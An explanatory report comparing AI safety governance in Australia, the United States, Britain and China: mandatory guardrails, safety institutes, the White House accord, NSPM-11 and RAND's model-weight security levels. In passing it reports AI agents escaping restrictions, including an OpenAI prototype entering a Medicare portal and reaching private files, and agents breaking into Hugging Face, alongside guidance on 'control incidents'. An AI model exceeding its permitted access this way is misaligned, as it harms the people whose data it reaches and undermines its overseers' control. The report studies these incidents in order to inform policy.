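Australia came close to adopting binding AI rules in 2024 but then abandoned them. That September, the industry and science minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Companies would have had to test a system before putting it on the market, monitor it afterwards and ensure a person could intervene. People harmed by an AI decision could have challenged it (Abbott, 2024, *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI*). Companies that wanted to start early could use a voluntary standard immediately.

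The government abandoned the mandatory version. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 focuses on data centres, telecommunications and training, and relies mainly on existing law for safety. *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) notes that the change coincided with the start of Donald Trump's second presidency. The timing is suggestive but does not show that American pressure caused the change. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, also favoured using existing law.

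The ADM+S centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, republished an article by the legal researchers Bello y Villarino and Fraser. Its headline claims that the official safety plan "isn't much more than a single dot point". They mean action 7 of the plan, which states that existing frameworks "can apply to AI and other emerging technologies" and commits the government to monitoring AI and responding to challenges "as they arise". The plan also provides for an AI Safety Institute.

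The headline exaggerates the plan's brevity, since an institute with staff and a testing programme is more than a dot point. But it is fair about the plan's limited force. The commitment to monitor does not specify who will monitor, what they will look for or what finding would lead to a new rule, and action 7 gives AI developers nothing new to do.

The government's defence is that AI will affect every part of society, so every regulator should deal with it. Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, argued in a July 2026 speech, *AI Safety Forum*, that consumer, medical, workplace and online safety laws already exist and that the government can strengthen them where necessary. He called this "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors". The argument works well for a hospital's diagnostic system, because the medical regulator already knows how to assess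 a device and can act without waiting for a new law.

Relying on existing law works less well where no sector's regulator is clearly responsible. Bello y Villarino and Fraser argue that it is difficult to decide who is liable under existing law because AI systems act partly on their own and are hard to explain. Australian courts have heard almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law. Even within government, officials face at least 21 mandatory or nearly mandatory policies on using AI. A small company would need expensive legal advice to find out what these older laws require, and might still get no clear answer.

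### An institute that is not a regulator

By July 2026 Australia's AI Safety Institute was running, and Charlton said it had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. It also advises regulators and takes part in international work on AI governance. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which houses the institute, says it collaborates with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding, so its access, like AISI's, depends on agreements with developers.

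One of the institute's projects concerns groups of AI agents. Charlton compared them to city traffic, in which every driver can obey the rules and still end up in a jam. If businesses use agents to negotiate contracts and arrange deliveries, one agent could pass a malicious instruction to many others without any one company seeing the whole problem. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, is helping to develop a framework for such risks. CSIRO, the national science agency, leads another project on how people can supervise and verify capable systems, with results expected later in 2026.

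These are useful subjects for a small institute because they add to foreign work instead of repeating it. The May 2026 agreement with AISI should help with the rest. The UK government says the two institutes will share findings, develop common testing methods and possibly exchange staff. It is too early to judge the quality of Australia's own testing. In July, Charlton did not name a model the institute had tested or report a result.

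Charlton also compared AI to aviation, where no aircraft may fly without a certificate of airworthiness. The plan falls short of that model because an aviation authority can refuse a certificate or ground an aircraft, whereas the institute can only advise. Weatherall (2026) responded to the speech in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, also published by the ADM+S centre, and called for more ambition.

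### The Medicare breach

By the time of Charlton's speech, an AI agent had broken into an Australian government system, though the government did not yet know. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model still in training got around its restrictions and entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It reached private files as well as public ones. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general email address that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). The government has said it knows of no personal medical records among the files.

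Australia's approach then changed quickly. On 8 October Charlton said voluntary codes are often too weak when companies are under competitive pressure, and detailed rules go out of date with each new generation of models. The Russian technology site iXBT reported that Charlton suggested the law should instead set a standard for how companies manage risk, as it does for workplace safety and banking. Companies would have to find, test and report the risks of their own systems.

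On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory protections for frontier AI companies that operate in Australia. The companies would have to secure their models throughout development, allow independent evaluation, publish a safety framework and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) cautions that there is no draft law or start date, and that the government has not set a threshold for which models count as frontier AI.

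The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. One was to consider making it a criminal offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Accepting this does not commit the government to creating the offence. Bello y Villarino and Fraser's dot-point criticism was fair when they made it in March. The government's plans have since moved well beyond it, but Australian law has not.

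### Can testing work if nobody has to act on it?

The table compares the current position with the two proposals.

| Question | Both countries in December 2026 | British MPs' proposal | Australian government's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can testers insist on seeing a model? | No, access is by agreement | Yes, for designated high-risk systems | Yes, for frontier AI |
| Must developers report AI incidents? | No general AI duty | Yes, including near misses | Yes, "rapidly" |
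| Can an authority stop a release on safety grounds? | No general power over AI models | Yes | Not specified |
| How far has it got? | | Recommendation to ministers | Government policy, with legislation being drafted |

British experience suggests that testing can work without legal duties when those who receive the results already want to act on them. The NCSC's job is to warn organisations about attacks, so it used the Zero Energy findings at once. A developer usually wants to fix a jailbreak because it embarrasses the company and annoys customers. In these cases better tests lead to better protection, and a law would add little.

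Companies have different incentives when the right response is to delay a profitable model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back models in 2026, so voluntary restraint is possible, but they acted on their own tests and thresholds. There is no public example of AISI's findings stopping a release, and if a company disagreed with the institute about a serious danger, the company would make the final decision.

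Australia changed its policy because of a break-in that its institute had no part in discovering. Better testing in Canberra would not have helped, because OpenAI's prototype was still in training and nobody outside the company had a right to examine it. For this kind of failure, even a simple legal duty is more useful than a sophisticated test, since a duty to report the incident would have brought the news forward by up to three months.

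Legal duties to test AI are weak without good testers. A company could satisfy an Australian requirement for independent evaluation with a superficial test if the regulator could not recognise it as superficial. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where qualified testers will come from and how anyone will know that they are competent. Australia is still recruiting testers for its planned requirement. Britain already has many, although it has no such requirement, so the agreement between the two institutes could help Australia sooner than training its own specialists would.

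Neither country's market is large enough to guarantee that American developers will comply. A company could withhold a model from Australia rather than open it to inspection, which would protect Australians from some misuse but not from a foreign attacker using the same model. Both countries would also have to decide which results require action. Zero Energy was solved in every completed run, but with safeguards off and from inside the network. A regulator would need to know in advance whether such a result is enough to delay a release, or whether the developer can avoid the delay by showing that the safeguards work.

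## The United States: voluntary commitments, audits and protection of model weights

The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments to make frontier AI companies check their safeguards. It does so even though it has much less reason than Britain or Australia to worry that a strict law would lead American developers to withhold their models, since the developers have their headquarters in the United States. It sets firmer conditions mainly when its armed forces and intelligence agencies buy AI.

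### What six companies promised

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for all AI, including systems far less capable than people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits. First, each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The monitoring covers risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The company must also ensure its models do not hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them. Fourth, an independent committee of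 the board of directors receives the reports and ensures the company fixes any problems.

The monitoring is a technical safeguard, and the other three layers are institutional. The accord does not cover the whole American industry. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

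The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the president's AI task force on 3 December. The table combines Reuters' report of the White House statement, published in The Standard as *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, with a fuller quotation in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet.

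| Deadline | What each company is to do | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "Agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor its models | "Agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for its controls | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

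The auditors are due a month before the standards, so a company might have to agree on the scope of an audit before it has decided what its controls must achieve. The December deadline requires only a plan for the technical controls, and the companies will choose their own dates for carrying it out. The phrase "minimum internal standards" also does not make clear whether all six companies will share one minimum or each will write its own.

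### What the auditors are to examine

Auditors are to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. If a filter is intended to block 80% of requests for help with cyberattacks and it blocks 81%, it operates as intended, but almost one request in five still gets through. The December statement describes the auditor's job more broadly, as monitoring "model safety", but leaves unclear whether this changes the scope of the audit.

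The accord also does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* notes. It provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies have promised to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may settle some of these questions among themselves.

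Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks, and customers could mistake the favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of the auditors' work. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so it would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. But the gaps are visible in the one-page document itself, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but also finds that it leaves questions unanswered.

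Anthropic had arranged a more intrusive outside check eleven days before the accord. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in "embedded evaluation", according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*. Evaluators from Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will have the employee-like access that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed. They can observe a model during training, question staff and follow decisions about its release. An auditor who arrives after the model is finished would have to reconstruct much of this from documents.

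Access does not make the evaluators independent, though. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The company acknowledges that no industry standards exist for embedded evaluators' access or reporting, and would prefer long-term funding from the state or a common pool. It is also discussing trials in which non-profit groups, including the evaluation organisation METR, would use their own money. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. A good test would be whether the evaluators can publish a finding that Anthropic disputes and still keep their access.

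### Who sees the results, and what follows from failure

Under the accord, audit results go to the committee of the company's board. The published terms do not require the company to share them with the government, customers or the public. The committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, but it has no deadline and no duty to delay a release in the meantime. If an auditor found a serious weakness a week before a launch, the directors would decide what to do, and outsiders might never find out.

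NDTV Profit notes that the accord has no penalties or means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that turning the steps into law might make sense later, and promised to carry them out regardless.

Some officials want the government to do more than trust the companies. Scott Kupor, vice-chair of the task force, suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor also pointed to existing product liability and corporate responsibility laws. Those laws may deter carelessness, but a liability case normally begins after someone has been harmed, and the laws would not give officials a reason to see an audit report before a model's release.

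At its first meeting, the task force decided to develop ways for AI laboratories to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It also planned a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, but did not discuss new laws or rules (NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*). A reliable warning system would be valuable even without penalties, because an agreed contact and deadline could have shortened OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach.

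### CAISI and the secret benchmark

The US government's testing centre is best known as CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of the standards agency NIST and was originally called the US AI Safety Institute. The *2025 AI Action Plan* assigned it to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and to look for security weaknesses in foreign models. Like the British institute, it has no power to block a release. It was renamed again after Trump's order on terminology, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

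Under an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the US government asks developers to let it examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*, a classified benchmark of cyber capability determines which models the order covers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026), but heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* criticised it for setting no concrete measures to strengthen the security of AI itself.

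The White House does not plan to publish the framework for these tests. Semafor's *View* cites critics who object that regulators do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars. But it defends the secrecy, arguing that the science is too immature to certify any model as safe and that the government mainly wants early notice of capabilities it could use for attack or defence.

A published cyber test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. These risks are a good reason to keep some test material secret, but a weaker reason to hide everything else. The government could name the models it has tested and describe in general terms what result would cause concern, without revealing any tasks. Britain's AISI published the design and scores of Zero Energy, so outsiders could see that nobody had responded to the security alarms and take that into account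 when judging the result, which people outside the American process cannot do for its tests.

CAISI's work on incidents is more open. On 16 October it published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents on long tasks with little supervision. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Organisations should give agents only the access they need, have a quick way to stop them and expect agents to find mistakes in the controls. They should also assess the risks before a training run or test, and start it only when their leaders are satisfied with the safeguards.

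The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this definition if the agents chose that route themselves. If an agent had followed a malicious instruction that an attacker planted in a web page, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, and therefore mainly as a conventional security incident.

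This distinction helps engineers choose a remedy, but it would be less suitable as the trigger for an urgent report, because the victim suffers the same damage either way and investigators may need weeks to find out whether an attacker was involved. The agencies also define a near miss, which could help a developer learn from an escape attempt blocked by its controls.

### NSPM-11: the government as a customer

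The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets policy for AI in the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that do national security work. Trump signed it on 5 June 2026. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

Adoption means removing obstacles to AI use and making the best frontier models available to national security staff without delay. Adaptation means adjusting commercial or open-source models to the government's needs, and building models internally where commercial ones are unsuitable. Assurance means that systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Agencies must test and verify them and protect them against attack. Accountability means that commanders and agency heads are responsible for lawful use, and that AI must not be used for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

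Most of the technical safeguards fall under assurance, and most of the institutional ones fall under accountability. Adoption and adaptation concern government use of AI, but they are not strictly "application of results", because test findings do not have to influence purchases.

Under the assurance pillar, agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off, weaken or substantially change an AI system that people depend on for their missions without the government's knowledge and approval. This unusual condition for suppliers could, for example, prevent a military unit from losing its planning software during an operation because a supplier has changed its terms of use.

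But the same condition could delay a safety fix. If a developer discovers that hidden instructions in a document can make its model leak secrets, it could restrict the model for ordinary customers the same day, but might need official approval before making that change to a military system. The memorandum sets no time limit for that approval. An agency could reduce the problem by agreeing on an emergency procedure in the contract.

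Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly show "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two of the president's senior assistants within 30 days. Losing contracts is a much stronger consequence than anything in the accord, but it matters only to companies that want government work. The memorandum also does not define how many failures make a pattern. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the pillars into contract requirements (Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*), which may supply the missing detail.

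The memorandum is fairly precise about who must act and by when. By 3 September 2026, 90 days after it was signed, officials were to update the policy on autonomous weapons, issue rules on AI in national security systems and prepare a plan for computing facilities, including a test range. By 3 October they were to produce standard test methods and a strategy with baseline security practices. They were also to form partnerships with willing companies by that date to protect American models from theft and from "distillation", in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. The White House reviews the test methods before publication "where appropriate", and a separate annex is classified, so the public may see only part of the work.

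Opinions differ on whether the memorandum strengthens or weakens safeguards. The Council on Foreign Relations reads it as an attempt to manage the government's dependence on technology it does not own, with both speed and safeguards required. Small Wars Journal notes that it keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability but drops the requirement for several layers of review before deployment. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays lip service to constitutional rights.

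The deadlines give the critics some support. Agencies had 120 days both to make it quicker to buy the latest models and to produce the standard test methods, but the faster buying did not have to wait for the tests. If the methods came late, agencies could be bringing in new models under the quicker procedure while each decided for itself what counted as a sufficient test.

NSPM-11 also divides the AI "technology stack" into five parts: hardware and infrastructure, data, models and systems, security measures, and applications. Kemba Walden, a former acting National Cyber Director, has also proposed a five-layer scheme, but an investment firm published it and it has no official force. The parts in NSPM-11 help an agency work out where a system might fail. The accord's four layers describe who checks whom inside a company, so an organisation could use both without duplicating work.

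### Security Level 3 for model weights

Neither the accord's four layers nor the December deadlines specifically mention the theft of model weights. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company monitors its models as promised without checking whether an employee could copy one. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, has published the most detailed recent American proposal for filling this gap.

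RAND's work on protecting model weights began with five security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable kind of attacker, from amateurs with little money to the best-resourced states. RAND (2024) gave the example of an attack that an amateur would have less than a 20% chance of carrying out and a leading state more than an 80% chance. The study identified 38 ways someone might steal weights. It presented the levels as guidelines for companies, not as legal requirements.

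RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on 25 August, translates Security Level 3, the middle level, into 262 security controls against 31 highly feasible attack routes. The controls are meant to protect weights from organised criminals and from insiders, such as dishonest employees. RAND adapted them from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a long-established catalogue covering subjects such as computer access, staff screening and physical protection. Many auditors and government suppliers already know the catalogue, so they could check an AI company without first learning a new system.

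The protective measures in the 2024 study combine such controls against insiders. The company first gathers all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, so that it knows what it has to guard, and then reduces the number of people with access. It strengthens the interfaces to those systems so that an authorised person cannot easily move the weights out, and runs an insider threat programme to detect suspicious behaviour. Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running, when ordinary encryption of stored files no longer helps.

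These measures follow the barrier model and share its main weakness. If the same administrator can grant access, change the export limits and delete the logs, one dishonest person can defeat three controls. An auditor who only counted controls would miss this. Separating those powers may add more security than adding another control that the same administrator can switch off.

RAND considers Level 3 feasible within six to twelve months, with companies introducing the controls in stages. A company starting from nothing would have to introduce about 22 controls a month to finish in a year, or 44 a month to finish in six months. A large developer will already have many of them. But even a large developer that began on the day of publication and took only six months would finish in late February 2027, after the accord's January deadline. The companies could still adopt Level 3 as their minimum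 standard in January and set a later date for meeting it.

The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that frontier companies are already at roughly Level 3. This is only one outside estimate, and an audit against the 262 controls would be a much better test. The same article describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached the Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. Reaching a model is less serious than stealing its weights, because the developer can close the account. The breach still shows that a company has to protect more than its own staff and computers.

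RAND started the work itself and funded it from its own income and philanthropic gifts, so Level 3 is not government policy. The government could make Level 3 binding on its suppliers through the baseline security practices ordered by NSPM-11. The accord's signatories could also write it into their auditors' instructions, which would give the auditors a list of specific items to check, something they currently lack. RAND has separately studied how other high-risk industries enforce security standards.

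A developer's training methods are also worth stealing, because a rival who learns them may be able to build a similar model without copying the weights. A companion report from RAND identifies 44 attack routes for such "algorithmic insights" and says they are harder to protect than weights because the knowledge is spread among many people and places. It adds that the measures at the lower security levels are close to good industry practice, and that most frontier developers might already be taking them.

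A more basic limit for a national security programme is that RAND did not design Level 3 to stop the most capable foreign states. Level 5 is meant to do that. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for AI data centres that could plausibly resist the highest-priority operations of the world's strongest cyber powers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings for running trained models at this level, with strictly separated systems and one-way data connections. RAND believes they can be built now with proven technology. But their limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would be difficult for a company that updates a public chatbot every few weeks. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, while most commercial models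 would have to run in places that a determined state has a better chance of breaking into.

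## When is a framework too vague, and does it matter?

A provision in an AI security programme is vague if it leaves open who must act, what they must do, by when, how anyone will check or what happens if they fail. Critics often call these programmes vague, but sometimes the real fault is that a provision is voluntary, covers too few systems or depends on an understaffed body, which clearer wording would not fix.

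RAND's Security Level 3 for model weights is specific enough that an auditor could check all 262 controls, but no developer has to adopt them. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will bind providers of high-risk systems and carries fines, but it doesn't specify what level of security is "appropriate". South Korea's duty to report AI incidents is binding but applies only to very large models.

Enforcement of HIPAA, the American law that protects patients' records, is an example of underfunding. The law covers more than a million health care providers, insurers and related organisations. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND, reports that the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and was down to 60 at one point, while incidents and complaints rose substantially. With 60 investigators, there were more than 16,000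 organisations for each one, too many to check however clear the law was.

### Five questions for any provision

The definition of vagueness gives five questions to ask about a provision. The table applies them to one line in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 about risks to the public, national security or human survival, and to the American companies' promise to hire outside auditors.

| Question | China: "take timely measures" | United States: hire an external auditor |
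|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Not stated | Six named companies |
| What must they do? | Take "measures" of any kind | Hire an auditor, with no set qualifications |
| By when? | "Timely" | 31 December 2026 |
| How is it checked? | Not stated | No outside check in the published accord |
| What follows from failure? | Nothing directly, because the framework is guidance | No penalty |

The Chinese line answers almost nothing on its own. Elsewhere in the framework, TC260 gives companies the main responsibility for AI security, which partly answers the first question. But a model's developer, the company that runs a service on the model and the regulator could each still wait for another to act.

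This is a test for duties, and TC260 only gives advice, so we shouldn't expect its framework to set a penalty. The other gaps still matter, because a company that wants to follow a recommendation needs to know whether it applies to them and what it involves. TC260 can write more clearly, as it did when it advised operators to revoke a retired agent's credentials.

The American promise is much clearer about who must act and by when. If the companies name their auditors, anyone will be able to see on 1 January 2027 whether they kept the promise. But a company could keep it by hiring an unsuitable firm for a very limited audit. The test therefore measures clarity, not ambition. For example, a law that fined developers for not sending a ministry their postal address by a set date would pass on all five questions without making anyone safer.

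A scheme can be voluntary and still have clear consequences for failure. Cloud companies choose whether to join FedRAMP, the American programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Those that join know they can lose their approval, and with it their federal customers, if they stop meeting the requirements.

### Scoring a whole programme

A fair comparison of how vague countries' programmes are would need to score many provisions, because one vague sentence does not show that a whole programme is vague. In *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*, a United Nations University report, Chin, Raho and colleagues (2025) compare China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. They examine seven components, including each country's regulators, binding measures and technical standards, across self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data. They conclude that policymakers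 should prioritise "deepening normative specificity", or making their norms more specific. But they do not score how specific each programme is, so their report cannot show which country's is vaguest. The Chinese AI company SenseTime funded the work.

The five questions could provide such a score. Two careful readers would separately record which questions each provision answers. If they disagreed about who must act, that would be evidence of vagueness. The results would be more useful as five percentages than as one average. South Korea's action plan, for instance, would score much higher on who must act and by when than on what they must achieve.

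Even a good score would reveal little about implementation. American health care organisations had legal duties to protect electronic records, but in the early years the government relied mainly on the organisations to assess their own compliance. When officials began auditing a sample, they found that many lacked basic safeguards. A study of implementation would need evidence of this kind as well as the text of the law.

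### What goes wrong when duties are vague

The most basic problem with a vague duty is that nobody can check whether a developer has met it. Suppose an AI agent starts copying files it is not authorised to access, and its developer shuts it down nine days later. An inspector thinks nine days was too slow, while the developer says it needed the time to find the cause. If the rule only requires "timely" action, it doesn't settle which of them is right.

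Companies also have a reason to choose the cheapest interpretation. A developer that interprets "timely" as one hour has to pay people to watch its systems at night, while a rival that interprets it as one week does not. Mitch and colleagues warn that flexible requirements can lead companies to spend too little on critical areas of security, and argue that developers may neglect security if they believe their competitors are doing so. A clear requirement helps a careful company because its rivals have to pay for the same measures.

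Vague wording also gives officials too much choice. If nearly every company has broken a duty on some reading of it, a regulator can punish a company it dislikes and leave a favoured one alone. TC260's framework carries this risk if regulators use it as the ruler Wen Yuheng described. The framework is less than three months old, so it is too early to tell whether officials will use it selectively.

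Some companies react to uncertainty by doing too much. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008), which draws mainly on British financial regulation, notes that companies may become quite conservative if they don't know what a regulator will accept. Their reaction probably depends on what they have to lose. The American accord has no penalties, so the greater danger there is that companies will choose the least demanding interpretation. Companies are more likely to be cautious when a regulator can block their products, as in 2023, when Chinese developers held back chatbots until the rules were ready.

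### Rules, standards and the cost of detail

Legal scholars have also found good reasons to leave detail out. The economic argument comes from Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, who compares two ways of giving a law its content. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, lawmakers decide beforehand what people may do. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a judge or official decides afterwards whether someone's conduct was acceptable. (This is a different meaning from "standard" in the name of a technical document. A technical standard that lists exact tests is closer to one of Kaplow's rules.)

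Rules usually take more effort to write than standards, because lawmakers have to work out the details. They are usually easier to use, because a standard leaves people to work out what the law requires of them and officials to judge each case. A detailed rule is therefore worth the extra effort only if enough people use it before it goes out of date.

As an invented example, suppose a detailed rule on testing AI agents costs $2 million more to write than a general duty, but saves $20,000 each time a company or inspector applies it. The rule pays for itself after 100 uses. If it is used 50 times a year and lasts four years, it saves $4 million, twice its extra cost. If new technology makes it useless after one year, it saves only $1 million, and the general duty would have been cheaper.

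In its best form, the argument that detail dates too quickly supports detailed rules for common systems such as customer service chatbots, where thousands of companies face the same problem. General duties make more sense for frontier developers, because there are few of them and their technology changes fast.

This calculation leaves out the harm that occurs while the law is still unclear. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires before they act. Under a general duty, companies may learn what the law requires from a case against the first company to break it. That is tolerable when the harm is a misleading advertisement, but it is a bad way to learn how well a company should guard its model weights, because by then the weights have been stolen.

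*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how detailed a law is from when lawmakers or judges supply the detail. A long document can therefore leave the important decisions until later. TC260's framework distinguishes many kinds of risk, often precisely, but leaves companies and regulators to decide how much protection is enough. Adding more risks would make the framework more detailed without making those decisions easier.

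### Principles in British finance

Black's main example is the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the British financial regulator. It had 11 broad principles, such as treating customers fairly and conducting business with due care, and several thousand pages of more detailed material. The FSA argued that detailed rules had failed to prevent misconduct, and that principles would last longer in a changing market and be easier for senior managers to understand. It also thought that long rulebooks encouraged companies to follow the letter of the rules and ignore their purpose.

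Principles can let a regulator punish conduct that no specific rule covers. Five traders at the bank Citigroup in London developed a program that placed sell orders on several European markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets for days but broke no specific rule, because nobody had foreseen such a strategy. In 2005 the FSA used two of its principles to fine the bank £4 million and make it give up its profit of £9.96 million.

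AI developers could cause similar surprises. A list of forbidden hacking methods might have missed the route that OpenAI's agents took into Hugging Face, but a general duty to keep test systems contained would cover any route.

However, the Citigroup case also gives critics grounds for complaint, because the FSA had initially said it would not punish companies for breaching principles alone and then changed its mind. Black argues that principles work only if the regulator communicates its goals clearly and enforces them predictably, companies want to do more than the minimum, and both sides trust each other. Black adds that a culture of litigation makes this even harder, which is particularly relevant to the United States.

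A regulator may have to do more work to use principles well than to enforce a list of rules. The FSA later explained what treating customers fairly meant by setting six goals and publishing examples of good and poor practice. It also supervised firms closely, examining financial products from their design until after their sale. In 2008 Black could not yet tell whether this work had reduced mis-selling.

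The FSA also found a partial answer to selective enforcement. It promised to treat industry-written guidance that it had approved as a "shield" and not a "sword". Following the guidance gave a company some protection against punishment, and the FSA would not use a failure to follow it against a company. Chinese regulators could make the same promise about TC260's framework. Companies would then have a reason to follow the framework, and officials would have less opportunity to use it against companies they disliked.

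The financial crisis severely damaged the reputation of principles-based regulation, but detailed rules did not do much better, according to *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010). The crisis is therefore weak evidence for replacing principles with longer rulebooks. Black's 2008 study had already recommended using both, with rules to clarify principles and principles to catch companies that exploit gaps in the rules.

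### What RAND found in other dangerous industries

Mitch and colleagues looked for lessons in American industries that already have to protect dangerous materials or sensitive data. They say they studied seven security regimes, though one of their tables lists eight. These cover nuclear power, chemical plants, electricity, health care, payment cards and government contractors. They also reviewed the literature and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025.

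They identified four elements that a regime needs:

- **Leadership and capacity:** a body with the legal authority, expertise and staff to run the regime.
- **Requirements:** a statement of what companies must protect and how well.
- **Verification:** audits, inspections, reports or automated scans that show whether companies comply.
- **Enforcement:** fines, the loss of a licence or contract, or bad publicity.

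Where one element was weak, fewer companies complied and gaps in security were more common. The last three elements correspond closely to questions in the five-question test, but capacity does not. A law can name an inspector without funding one, so anyone using the test should also ask whether the body responsible for checking has enough people to do it.

Chemical plants are the clearest example of general duties that became checkable. Under a federal programme called CFATS, plants with certain quantities of high-risk chemicals had to meet 18 broad security goals, such as deterring theft and controlling access. Each plant assessed its own weaknesses, chose its own security measures and wrote a plan explaining how they would meet the goals. Officials reviewed the plan and worked with the plant to improve it. If they found gaps, the plant often had to set out specific steps and dates for closing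 them.

Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university that keeps dangerous chemicals for research. A fence around an open campus would be expensive and fairly useless, while locks and identity checks at one building could work well. The requirement to "control access" is too vague for an inspector to check, but once the university has an approved plan to put card readers on four doors, the inspector can visit and try the doors.

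An independent review found that the government had not updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, so even broad goals did not keep the regime up to date. The programme's legal authority then expired in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce it, and any plants that still have good plans no longer have to follow them.

Precise requirements also fail if nobody properly checks compliance. The payment card industry has detailed security rules, but some of the scanning tools used to test companies missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The US Defense Department let contractors confirm their own compliance with its cybersecurity requirements. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors without basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well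 as a password. The department now requires independent assessments for many contractors.

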